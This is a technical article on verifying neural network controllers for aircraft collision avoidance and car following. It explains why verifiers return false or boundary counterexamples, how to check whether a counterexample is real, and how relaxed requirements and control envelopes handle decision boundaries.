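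Suppose the margin grows by 0.01 for every foot of distance from the boundary, and the bound is 0.5 too low. The verifier can then prove nothing within 50 feet of the boundary. With the same figures, training error caused a 50-foot shift, but using smaller boxes reduces only the verifier's error, not the network's. If halving the boxes halves the verifier's error, the unproved strip on each side of the boundary shrinks to 25 feet.

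That works for boxes beside the boundary. When the boundary passes through a box, the network uses two actions there, so no bound, however good, can prove that it gives the same action throughout the box.

### What splitting costs

Splitting works, but it requires many boxes near a decision boundary. Suppose the verifier divides a space with n inputs into boxes of width w. The boundary is a surface with n − 1 dimensions, so the number of boxes it crosses is proportional to (1/w)ⁿ⁻¹. Halving the width multiplies that number by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 2 for a network with two inputs and 16 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five.

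This work shrinks the unproved region slowly. Each new box has 1/32 of the volume of an old one, so 16 times as many boxes still cover half the old volume. To cut the unproved share of the input space to a tenth, the verifier needs about ten times as many boundary boxes for a network with two inputs, and about 10,000 times as many for one with five.

These figures assume that the verifier splits only the boxes where a proof has failed. A uniform grid is even worse, because halving the box width in five dimensions splits every box into 32, including those already verified.

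MathWorks' MATLAB example *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides each of the network's five inputs into 12 parts, which gives 248,832 boxes, and checks whether the advisory at the centre of each box holds throughout it. The verifier proved this for 35.5% of the boxes, all of them "clear of conflict". It found no violations and left the other 160,498 boxes unproved. Each box spans 30 degrees in both angles and about 5,000 feet in distance, so many of the proofs may have failed because the bounds were loose. The verdict "unproven" does not distinguish those boxes from the ones in which the advisory really changes. The check took 16 seconds, but dividing each input twice as finely would give almost eight million boxes.

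MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Using Adaptive Mesh* (2026) examines the network used after a "clear of conflict" advisory. It fixes the distance at 15,000 feet, the own speed at 954.6 feet per second and the intruder's speed at 1,050 feet per second, while the bearing and the relative heading each vary over a full circle. The program starts with the full range of both angles as one box. It cuts a box in half across its wider side only if the verifier cannot prove that the advisory at the box's center holds throughout the box. It then tries again on the smaller boxes, until they reach a minimum width.

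After 53,973 boxes, the program had proved 99.01% of the square stable. About half of these were intermediate boxes that it cut in two. The unproved parts were narrow bands where one advisory changes to another.

The tutorial's text gives the minimum width as 0.1 radians, but its code sets 0.01. The number of boxes is consistent only with the code, because a minimum of 0.1 would have stopped the halving at about 8,000 boxes. At a distance of 15,000 feet, a bearing difference of 0.01 radians is about 150 feet sideways, so the unproved bands are thin but not negligible.

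The 99.01% covers only a two-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional input space, so the proof does not extend to an intruder at 15,001 feet. A boundary that runs straight across the slice passes through roughly 600 boxes of the minimum width. At the same relative resolution in all five inputs, a similar boundary would pass through about 600⁴, or 130 billion, boxes. The result also concerns only stability, and a box in which the network gives the wrong advisory everywhere counts as stable.

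MathWorks suggests that the remaining bands may need finer resolution or stronger algorithms. Either would narrow the bands but could not eliminate them, because every point on the boundary lies in some box.

A safety requirement can avoid this problem if the edge of its forbidden region is some distance from the network's boundary. The verifier can then stop splitting once its error is smaller than the margin at that edge. Halving the distance means halving the width of the boxes, which again multiplies their number by up to 16 with five inputs. At the meeting points in VerticalCAS, where the network has to switch at one exact place, the distance is zero, so no box is small enough.

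### Learning from the failed attempt

The splitting described so far does not use the false counterexample itself. But a failed proof shows where in the box any violation must be, so the verifier can focus on that part.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two scores:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The requirement is y₂ > y₁, so the margin y₂ − y₁ must be positive. The second unit is always positive and causes no approximation error. The first unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so its sign is uncertain, and the verifier bounds its output above by 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, which falls to −0.5 when both inputs are −1, although the true margin there is 0.5.

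The method assumes that a violation exists and works out where it could be, instead of halving the box. A violation would have to lie where 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0, which requires x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3. In that corner, x₁ − x₂ ranges only from −1/3 to 1, so the upper line fits the ReLU more closely. The new lower bound on the margin is 0.25, which is positive, so the assumed violation cannot exist and the requirement holds in the whole box.

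The researchers tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one network, the original linear bounds proved that a small disturbance could not change the answer for 14 of 50 images, and the refined bounds proved this for 35. The method is still incomplete. Raising the limit on repetitions from 5 to 20 gave proofs for two of the remaining 15 images, and raising it to 50 added none. The researchers also ignored rounding errors in the bounds, so the proofs are not fully rigorous.

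One of their shortcuts uses decision boundaries. If the network chooses the right action at the centre of a box and the wrong one elsewhere in it, the scores must tie somewhere between the two points. So when the action at the centre is right, the verifier can rule out every violation by showing that no tie exists in the box, and it can restrict its search to inputs where the approximate scores tie.

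### Simplifying the network and restoring it

Another approach, described in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), is to merge units until the network is small enough to verify easily, then undo some of the mergers if the result is too coarse. The general technique, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is common in model checking (the automated analysis of hardware and software designs), according to *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022).

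The requirement must have the form "the output never exceeds c". Adding a few units to the network puts most requirements in this form. The merged network's output must then never be lower than the original's. To make this possible, the method first splits each hidden unit into up to four copies, each of which pushes the output in only one direction. This leaves the function unchanged but can make the network four times as large.

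The method can then merge two units of the same kind. For units that raise the output, the merged unit takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source and the sum of the two outgoing weights. Suppose three such units receive the non-negative inputs x₁ and x₂ with weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging all three gives a unit with weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original units output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged unit outputs 4 in place of each. This makes the network's output too high, which is the safe direction to err for this requirement.

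The loop has four steps:

1. Merge units to get a small network.
2. Run a verifier on the small network. If the requirement holds there, it also holds for the original.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, replay it on the original network. If the original also breaks the requirement, the counterexample is real.
4. If it does not, split a merged unit and return to step 2.

Suppose the original network outputs 3 for some input and the merged network outputs 5. The difference doesn't matter if the requirement limits the output to 10, but if the limit is 4, the input becomes a false counterexample. Splitting a merged unit may lower the merged network's output to 3.5, so that the input no longer appears to break the requirement.

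The method also uses the false counterexample to help decide which unit to split off. For each original unit, it multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the unit's output on that input, and takes the largest product. In the three-unit example, the input (1, 0) gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the first unit, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The merger distorts the first unit most, so the method makes it a separate unit again.

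The loop must end, because enough splits restore the original network. But according to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the process is worthwhile only if it produces an answer before that point.

Elboher and colleagues combined their loop with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ran 90 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 20 hours each. The combination solved 58 queries, compared with 35 for Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks on which the loop succeeded were on average slightly larger than the originals (385 units versus 310). The researchers suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original units remained merged.

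On 900 queries about small disturbances to an input, the loop's median time was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for Marabou alone, but it solved only 805 queries to Marabou's 893. The loop appears to be very fast when a coarse network is enough and to add overhead otherwise.

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) reduced that burden with a preparation step that at most doubles the network instead of quadrupling it. They also added a second way to simplify the network, by freezing a unit at the highest value it can reach (or the lowest, if the unit lowers the output). Freezing is sometimes much more accurate than merging. In one of their small examples, the true output is 5, merging two units raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it to only 7.

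On ACAS Xu queries with the smallest disturbance, their tool took 50 seconds on average, while the two versions of Elboher's tool took 629 and 1,373. With the largest disturbance and a one-hour limit, it solved 886 of 900 queries, while Elboher's two versions solved 327 and 233. On the easiest digit-recognition queries, however, it was slower than Marabou alone, taking 100 seconds on average compared with 60.

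It is hard to say how much of this gain would carry over to decision boundaries. For their disturbance queries, Elboher and colleagues chose inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best, and a coarse approximation does well on such inputs. Near a boundary, the loop would probably have to restore more of the network before reaching an answer.

### Current practice

Today's tools still use most of these ideas, though the order of the steps has changed. Li and colleagues recommend that the verifier first search for a real counterexample by starting from many inputs and following the gradient of the actual function towards a violation. If that finds nothing, the verifier computes linear bounds once for the whole region. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the region and repeats both steps on each part. One common rule multiplies the box's width in each input by the absolute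 value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the input with the largest product, since it contributes most to the bound's range.

A tool that works this way keeps splitting when a bound is too loose, and returns "unknown" if time runs out. It does not report the lowest point of the loose bound as a counterexample. The competition's scoring also discourages guesses, because a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong verdict loses 150. A loose approximation is therefore more likely to give an engineer a timeout or an unproved box than a false counterexample. An unproved box has the same cause as a false counterexample and is likewise not evidence of a fault.

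For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, approximation of the network is now rarely the obstacle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times of mostly between a second or two and about a minute for individual ACAS Xu queries. Larger networks are still harder to verify, but training can make them easier. Li and colleagues report that a small flying robot's controller trained using the verifier's own bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

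Their tutorial also shows the zero-margin problem outside collision avoidance. To prove that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. At the resting point the function cannot fall any further, so the margin is exactly zero and a bound with any error fails. The tutorial's simplest example therefore allows the condition to be violated by a tiny amount, one millionth in the code. For continuous-time systems, the proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the resting point.

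### What a complete verifier leaves behind

A verifier can also remove the error by splitting on the state of each uncertain unit, as Reluplex does, rather than on the inputs. The bound is exact for each combination of states, and the number of combinations is finite, so given enough time this removes every false counterexample about the network, except those caused by rounding.

Splitting does not remove a boundary counterexample. Suppose that training left the constant in d at −0.01 instead of 0.1. The coarse bound then reaches its lowest value, −0.51, at x = 1. The true value there is 0.49, so this counterexample is false, and splitting at 0 removes it. The bound is then exact on both halves, and its lowest value is −0.01, at x = 0. This counterexample is real, because the second action wins for every x between about −0.007 and 0.02, and no further splitting can remove it.

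The same run can thus produce a false counterexample first and a real one after refinement. Completeness applies only to the query given to the verifier, so an exact analysis of the network does not correct an enlarged forbidden region or the coarse cells of a closed-loop analysis.

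## How to tell whether a counterexample is real

The five checks below first detect false counterexamples, then help separate harmless boundary counterexamples from real faults. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If a check shows that a counterexample is false, that input needs no further checks, but the verifier's query remains unresolved because another input in the same region may still violate the requirement.

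### 1. Run the input through the deployed network

The engineer runs the network on the input that the verifier returned, using the software, hardware and numerical precision that will control the aircraft, and notes which action the network selects. The output that the verifier reports can't replace this test. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, found that some tools reported no output, or one that differed from what ONNX Runtime, a standard program, computed from the same input. They ignored the reported outputs and judged each counterexample by its input alone.

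Some differences come from simple mistakes, such as feeding the network unscaled inputs or picking the highest score instead of the lowest. Others come from rounding. A computer rounds after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give two examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

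A network adds up thousands of products, and the rounding error depends on the order in which they are added. That order varies with the hardware and the software library, and on a parallel processor it can change from one run to the next. A verifier may therefore bound the exact output correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Using more digits in the verifier does not help, because it does not change how the deployed network rounds. A counterexample may not occur on the real hardware, or a property that the verifier proved may fail there. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, since its rounding error can be bounded.

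Rounding can explain a counterexample only if its margin is tiny. Suppose rounding changes the margin by up to 0.00001, and the margin grows by 0.01 per foot, as in the earlier examples. The decision boundary then moves by at most a thousandth of a foot. Rounding therefore cannot cause a counterexample in which the forbidden action wins by 0.02.

The replay has three possible outcomes:

- The network picks an allowed action by a clear margin. The counterexample is false, and the likely causes are a loose bound, a bug or a mismatch in the setup.
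- The two best scores are within rounding error of each other. The engineer should move the input slightly further into the violating region and try again. If the network never clearly picks the forbidden action, the violation may exist only because of rounding.
- The network clearly picks the forbidden action. The violation of the query is real, and the second check is next.

In 2025 the organisers of the verification competition found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that accepts a violation within a millionth. With the tolerance, the number of results counted as incorrect in the main track rose by 433, from 62 to 495. The number of accepted proofs fell by the same amount,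 so the tolerance had turned accepted proofs into errors. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of them, and some of those may have been real mistakes that the exact rule missed.

Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition changed the rule because a tolerance on the requirement changes the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another "refuted" the looser version, and both would count as correct. Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly inside the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overrule a proof.

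An engineer can draw the same distinction using the deployed system instead of the competition's reference computer. If the margin grows by 0.01 per foot of altitude, a change of 0.0001 in the margin corresponds to about an eighth of an inch.

Another option is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. One of them, CBMC, reported nonexistent violations on 121 tasks. With models of the mathematical library functions from MUSL, a C library, the number fell to 25. Another, PeSCo, certified 10 false properties. A third, ESBMC, made no mistakes without such models, but it reached a verdict on only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

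### 2. Test the input against the original requirement

The verifier may have checked a simplified requirement. Take the VerticalCAS encounter with a level-flying intruder again, but let the own aircraft's climb rate v vary between 0 and 2 feet per second. Six seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, "climb" alone is safe only if the intruder's relative altitude h is below

50 − (25 − v)²/16 feet.

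This limit rises from 10.9 feet at v = 0 to 16.9 feet at v = 2. A query prepared as in the 2019 study uses the lowest value, 10.9 feet, for the whole range. Suppose the verifier returns the input v = 2, h = 14, where the network advises "climb". The query forbids this advisory, but the original requirement allows it, because 14 is less than 16.9. Calculating the limit at v = 2 and comparing it with h is enough to show that this counterexample is false.

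That shows only that the network meets the requirement at one input. It could still violate it elsewhere in the region. Suppose the network switches from "climb" to "descend" at h = 10 + 3v. For every climb rate in the range, the switch is at least 0.9 feet below the true limit, so the network meets the requirement. A network that switches at h = 12 + 2v also advises "climb" at the returned input, but at v = 0 it advises "climb" up to 12 feet, which is above the limit of 10.9 feet. The same false counterexample can therefore come from a correct network or from one with a real violation nearby.

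Mosaic, the method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checks the whole neighbourhood exactly. It uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear:

1. Run the counterexample through the network and record which units are positive and which are zero.
2. Write each of these conditions as a linear inequality in the inputs. Together they describe a polytope, a region with flat sides, in which no unit changes state.
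3. Work out the scores inside the polytope. They are affine functions there, which means constants times the inputs, plus a constant.
4. Keep the part of the polytope where the network breaks the simplified requirement. This is the counterexample region.
5. Ask a solver whether any input in that region breaks the original, nonlinear requirement.

The last step uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas has a solution. For nonlinear formulas, the worst-case running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⱽ, where V is the number of variables. Giving the solver the entire VerticalCAS network would add 270 hidden units to the problem. Using the affine function instead leaves only the network's inputs as unknowns, and there are at most four of them.

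If the solver finds no violation in a region, Mosaic discards that region. If it discards every region, the requirement holds. Teuber and colleagues used this method to prove the "do not climb" network safe for intruders in level flight, which took about 21 minutes. If the solver does find a violation, the engineer should use the solver's input from then on, because the verifier's counterexample may have been spurious.

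### 3. Measure the distance to the boundary and the score gap

The engineer can also use the affine function to find how close the input is to the network's decision boundary. Dividing the margin by the size of its slope in one input variable gives the distance to the boundary along that variable. If the margin is 0.01 × (3 − h) and the counterexample is at h = 2 feet, the margin is 0.01 and the boundary is one foot away. This works only if the boundary lies in the same polytope. Otherwise the engineer has to continue in the same direction into the next polytope, or search in that direction for the point where the action changes.

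It is useful to record both the gap in the margin and the input distance it corresponds to. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to one foot if the margin changes by 0.01 per foot, but to 100 feet if it changes by 0.0001 per foot. Distances in different inputs should also be recorded separately, because comparing a foot of altitude with a second of warning requires choosing a scale.

The engineer should then look up the same input in the reference policy table. If the table also gives the forbidden advisory, the network may have copied it correctly, and further training on that table will not help. If the table gives an allowed advisory but the two advisories have almost equal scores, a small training error is a plausible cause. If the allowed advisory scores much better, the network's error is larger.

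A counterexample far from the boundary is not a boundary counterexample, but one near the boundary may still be part of a large fault. For example, the verifier may return an input one foot from the edge of a fault that is 500 feet wide.

### 4. Find the size of the violating region

For a linear requirement, a standard optimisation method called linear programming gives the lowest and highest value of each input within a counterexample region, and therefore how many feet or seconds the region spans. For a nonlinear requirement, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the region's size.

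A single region may be only part of a violation. A new polytope begins wherever a ReLU unit changes state, but the network may still output the forbidden action on the other side of the border. The engineer therefore has to join neighbouring regions before measuring them. The 49,428 regions that Mosaic found for one VerticalCAS network could be pieces of a few large faults, or they could be many thin strips, and the engineer cannot tell which from the count alone.

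Finding every region takes much longer than finding one. For the unsafe VerticalCAS networks, finding the first counterexample took between 2 minutes and 1.4 hours, while listing every region took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. Sampling around the counterexample is faster and can show that a violation is large, but not that it is small.

A boundary counterexample lies in a narrow strip or wedge beside the boundary where the required action changes. In the earlier example, this region was a triangle 3 feet high and 0.24 seconds wide. A violation that extends well away from the boundary needs another explanation, such as a bad policy or an error in the requirement.

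A narrow region can still matter in operation. With one decision per second, an encounter that crosses the widest part of that triangle has about a one-in-four chance of a decision falling inside it. The consequences then depend on how the aircraft move, which the first four checks do not cover.

### 5. Simulate the closed loop with a finer time step

The engineer now starts a simulation from the counterexample and lets the network make every later decision. Ideally, the engineer repeats this from several inputs, including some deep inside the violating region, and varies how the pilot and the intruder behave.

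The simulation has errors of its own. Many simulators use Euler's method, which holds the speed constant for a short step, moves the vehicle, and then updates the speed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it should stop after 40 metres. With 10 steps per second, the simulated car needs 41 metres, because it travels each step at the speed it had when that step began. With 100 steps per second, it needs 40.1 metres. If a stationary obstacle is 40.5 metres away, only the simulation with 10 steps per second shows a crash.

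Repeating the run with a finer step exposes this error. If a second run, using an action already proved safe, also ends in a crash, the simulator does not match the model used in the proof, or the proof's assumptions do not hold.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer used both of these tests in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their network controls a car that follows another in a single lane and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. With KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, they proved which actions keep the cars apart on a trip of any length. They then checked whether the network always takes one of those actions when a crash is still avoidable.

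The first network was unsuitable, so the researchers trained a smaller one with two layers of 16 units. During training, other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency brake at each decision. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but verification, which took 1.9 hours, still returned 11,059 counterexample regions.

The researchers ran simulations from a representative input in each region. They saw 4,852 crashes in normal simulated traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard. In 181 and 40 cases respectively, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, a result the proof had ruled out. The Euler step caused these emergency-stop crashes. In the example they plotted, the crash occurred with 10 steps per second and disappeared with 100.

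In almost all of these cases, the network's decisions still caused a crash with the finer step. The false crashes were the ones in the emergency-braking comparison, and most of the 4,852 and 8,713 crashes never involved this discrepancy.

Some regions produced no crash in either simulation, but the network still broke the requirement because it made a choice that the proof does not cover. The requirement accounts for every permitted behaviour of the car in front, whereas each simulation covers only one. The study did not measure how close the regions were to a decision boundary, so some may be boundary counterexamples, though any that lead to a crash are not harmless.

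The researchers blamed the training environment, which rarely made the car in front brake hard and probably covered too few starting positions. For the first network, they tested a monitor that replaces any choice not proved safe with braking. Behind a braking car, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs without the monitor and never crashed with it.

If a crash persists with a finer step and a safe action would have avoided it, that is strong evidence of a real fault. Finding no crash is much weaker evidence of safety and cannot replace a closed-loop proof.

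### The danger of dismissing border cases

Experts may want to skip these checks when a counterexample looks minor. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) describe an early case in *DeepSafe*. They grouped about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known advisories into clusters whose known inputs all had the same advisory. They then used Reluplex to search the 40 densest clusters for inputs where the network preferred a different advisory. They found 18 clusters completely safe and 6 with counterexamples.

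The network's developers suggested also requiring a counterexample to have the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. The researchers applied this criterion by searching two slices of each cluster with those three values fixed. They found no counterexample in the slices from 2 of the 6 clusters. The original counterexamples in those clusters may still be real, because an actual encounter can have headings and speeds outside the two slices.

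Counterexamples remained in the other four clusters. The ACAS Xu experts confirmed that these were valid but regarded them as border cases "not considered interesting or crucial enough". In three of the four cases that the paper illustrates, the network advises a strong turn in the opposite direction to the expected one. In the fourth, it advises a strong right turn instead of "clear of conflict".

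The experts may have been right, since a strong turn to either side may avoid an intruder that is straight ahead. But a strong turn towards the intruder could cause a collision. The paper reports no closed-loop simulation of these cases, so the experts' judgement is based on how close the cases were to a border.

Relying on expert judgement is easier to justify in some other applications. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, use "false positive" for a counterexample that a domain expert would not regard as a violation. If a network labels images, a person's opinion of the correct label may be the only standard available. For two aircraft, the equations of motion provide an independent standard because they determine whether the aircraft collide.

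If the engineer dismisses the first counterexample and closes the query, the rest of the region goes unchecked and may contain a serious fault. The engineer should instead exclude the part shown to be harmless and run the query again. Experience with normal operation is not a reliable guide here, since 1,000 clean test runs in the car study did not reveal the crashes found through verification.

### Causes, signs and remedies

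A counterexample can have more than one of these causes, so finding one does not rule out the others.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bound on the network | The deployed network picks an allowed action by a clear margin | Tighten the bounds or split the region |
| Rounding | The margin is tiny, and the action changes with the hardware, precision or order of operations | Replay on the deployed system; bound its rounding error |
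| Simplified requirement | The network picks the reported action, but the original requirement allows it | Check the original requirement over the whole counterexample region |
| Fault in the reference policy | The table gives the same forbidden advisory | Correct the table, then retrain |
| Small boundary error | The violation is a narrow strip beside the required switch, and the table scores both actions almost equally | Relax the requirement there and prove the closed loop safe |
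| Coarse simulation | The crash disappears with a finer time step, or a proved-safe action also crashes | Use a finer step and compare the simulator with the model |
| Real fault in the controller | The violation is wide, or leads to a crash that a finer step does not remove and a safe action avoids | Retrain and verify again, or add a monitor that overrides unsafe actions |

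## Requirements that allow more than one action near a boundary

If a network breaks a requirement only because it switches actions a few feet from the required place, an engineer can rewrite the requirement to accept either action near the switch. The rewriting is easy, but deciding where to accept either action is hard, and the published methods do this in very different ways.

### Allowed sets

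An exact requirement prescribes one action a(x) for each input x, while a relaxed requirement lets the network output any action in a set A(x). This set contains the actions from both sides when x is near the boundary, and only a(x) when x is far from it.

In the level-flight example, the exact requirement demands "climb" if the intruder is below the own aircraft (h negative) and "descend" if it is above. Allowing both actions within w feet of h = 0 gives:

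- {climb} for h below −w
- {climb, descend} for h from −w to w
- {descend} for h above w

The network with the margin 0.01 × (3 − h) switches from "climb" to "descend" at 3 feet. If w is 2, it fails because it still advises "climb" for h between 2 and 3 feet, where only "descend" is allowed. It passes exactly when w is at least 3.

Training can produce a network that meets a requirement of this kind. Under the exact version, the network passes with only one value of the constant in the output unit for "climb". With w = 5, that constant can change by anything from −0.08 to +0.02 and the network still passes, because it still switches actions within 5 feet of zero.

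The relaxed requirement is also easier to verify. "Climb" and "descend" have nearly equal scores around the switch, so a verifier with any error in its bounds cannot prove that one scores higher. Under the relaxed requirement, it only has to prove that the better of the two scores higher than every other advisory. If both score about 5 there and "clear of conflict" scores 2, the margin is 3, and a bound that is off by 0.5 is tight enough, even for a box that straddles the boundary.

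The margin is now smallest at the edges of the overlap. At h = w, "descend" leads by 0.01 × (w − 3). With w = 3 the margin is zero, so the requirement is true but a verifier that splits boxes would never finish. With w = 13 the margin is 0.1. For the proof to finish, the overlap needs to be somewhat wider than the network's error.

Existing verifiers can run this check without modification. For each action, the engineer collects the inputs where A(x) excludes it and uses the verifier to check whether the network ever selects that action there.

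The motion of the aircraft determines how wide the overlap w can safely be. Seven seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, either an ordinary climb or an ordinary descent avoids any level-flying intruder within about 36 feet of the own aircraft's altitude, so an overlap of 3 feet is safe. At 5.6 seconds, no overlap is safe. If an engineer instead chooses w to cover the network's errors, the network is bound to pass, even where the overlap is unsafe.

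An allowed set also doesn't limit how often the network switches. Inside the overlap, a network could advise "climb" at 1 foot, "descend" at 2 feet and "climb" again at 3 feet, and still pass. Reversals like these contributed to the near midair collisions in Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop analysis. The engineer can make A(x) also depend on the previous advisory, which is straightforward for VerticalCAS because it has a separate network for each previous advisory.

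### Safeable2

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Sharma, Jeannin and Kochenderfer proposed a relaxation that needs no width w. Their original check covered every state with at least one safeable advisory, meaning one after which a collision can still be avoided. The relaxed check, safeable2, covers only states with at least two. In those states the network may give any safeable advisory, and in all other states it may give any advisory.

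This removes the meeting points. At each one, "climb" is the only safeable advisory on one side and "descend" is the only one on the other, so the new check skips both sides. The network can then switch between the two advisories anywhere in the skipped region. The researchers noted that this region surrounds the states where no advisory is safeable, and that many of their counterexamples were there.

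With only two advisories to choose from, safeable2 would check nothing at all, because a state where both are safeable forbids neither. It has content only when there are more advisories. Suppose the system can choose between an ordinary climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute and a strengthened one at 2,500, and that it holds its choice to the end. From level flight, about 4.3 seconds before loss of horizontal separation, the strengthened manoeuvre changes altitude by 100 feet and the ordinary one by about 70. For a level-flying intruder, the safe choices are then:

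| Intruder's altitude | Advisories that give 100 feet of separation | Does safeable2 check it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 feet above | Descend, strengthened descent | Yes |
| 0 to 30 feet above | Strengthened descent | No |
| 0 to 30 feet below | Strengthened climb | No |
| More than 30 feet below | Climb, strengthened climb | Yes |

A network that changes from the strengthened climb to the strengthened descent at 3 feet passes, as intended, but so does one that changes at 25 feet. If the intruder is 24 feet above, the second network commands a climb towards it, which leaves 76 feet of separation, whereas a descent would have left 124. The skipped strip is about 60 feet deep, and within it a network passes safeable2 whether its boundary error is small or large.

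The skipped states are also the ones where a mistake is hardest to correct, since only one advisory still works. Meeting the original requirement guarantees that the system avoids every intruder that starts in the safeable region, but meeting safeable2 does not. An aircraft can start in a state with two safeable advisories, receive one of them, and a second later be in a state with only one safeable advisory, where the check does not constrain what the network advises.

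Genin and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*. They concentrate the check on the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety. This gives a guarantee for a large part of the state space, but the check still includes the states where exact switching causes problems.

The paper that proposed safeable2 left its evaluation to future work, and no later study appears to have tested it. Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, turned to closed-loop analysis later the same year. It is therefore unknown how many of the 3,957 counterexamples safeable2 would remove, or how many of those would be real faults. Rerunning the queries on the smaller region would give the first number fairly quickly, since the original run took 11 hours. The second would require a closed-loop analysis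 of each removed case.

### Control envelopes

An alternative is to prove first which actions are safe and then require the network to choose among them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* presents a method for this, VerSAILLE. Its starting point is a control envelope, an abstract controller that permits several actions in each state without choosing between them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer write the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with moving objects. The method has four steps:

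1. Prove that the system stays safe whichever permitted action the controller picks, for any number of decisions.
2. Derive from the envelope a formula that determines whether a given action is permitted in a given state. This formula defines the allowed set A(x).
3. Take from the proof its invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every permitted action. The network has to obey the formula only in states that satisfy this condition.
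4. Ask a verifier for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action is not permitted. If no such state exists, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network.

The researchers' running example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Their envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations depending on the gap and the closing speed. Suppose the car is closing at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and decides once a second. An acceleration is safe if the car can hold it for one second and then still avoid a crash by braking fully. With a gap of 30 metres, the car may choose any acceleration from −5 to about 3.5 metres per second squared. With 20 metres, it must not speed up, and just above 10 metres it must brake fully.

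In this example, physics sets the width of the allowed set, so nobody has to guess it. But at the edge of the region where a crash is avoidable, the set shrinks to a single value, and the requirement again leaves no room for approximation error. A car's software can avoid this problem by treating every command below −5 as −5. The network can then output commands well below −5 and meet the requirement with a margin for error. This doesn't work for a choice between climbing and descending, because overshooting in either direction gives the wrong advisory.

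For VerticalCAS, the researchers based the envelope on the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. They analyzed only intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the own aircraft. They considered cases where the own aircraft was climbing or descending at up to 100 feet per second, with 6 to 40 seconds until loss of horizontal separation. These ranges cover the networks' whole input space for level-flying intruders.

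The resulting requirement combines up to 112 conditions, many of them nonlinear. Expanding it naively could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Mosaic reduced this to about 19,000.

Only the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. Teuber and colleagues also searched, though not exhaustively, for counterexamples with climbing and descending intruders and found some even for these two networks, so the two proofs hold only for level flight.

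The omission of "clear of conflict" advisories is large, because they accounted for most of the counterexamples in the 2019 study. The results also exclude the network used after "clear of conflict", which selects the first alert in an encounter. A network that fails to alert when it should can pass this check.

The allowed set is still strict enough for verification to catch real faults, including the reversal from a climb to an equally steep descent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because some unlikely winds could make it fail.

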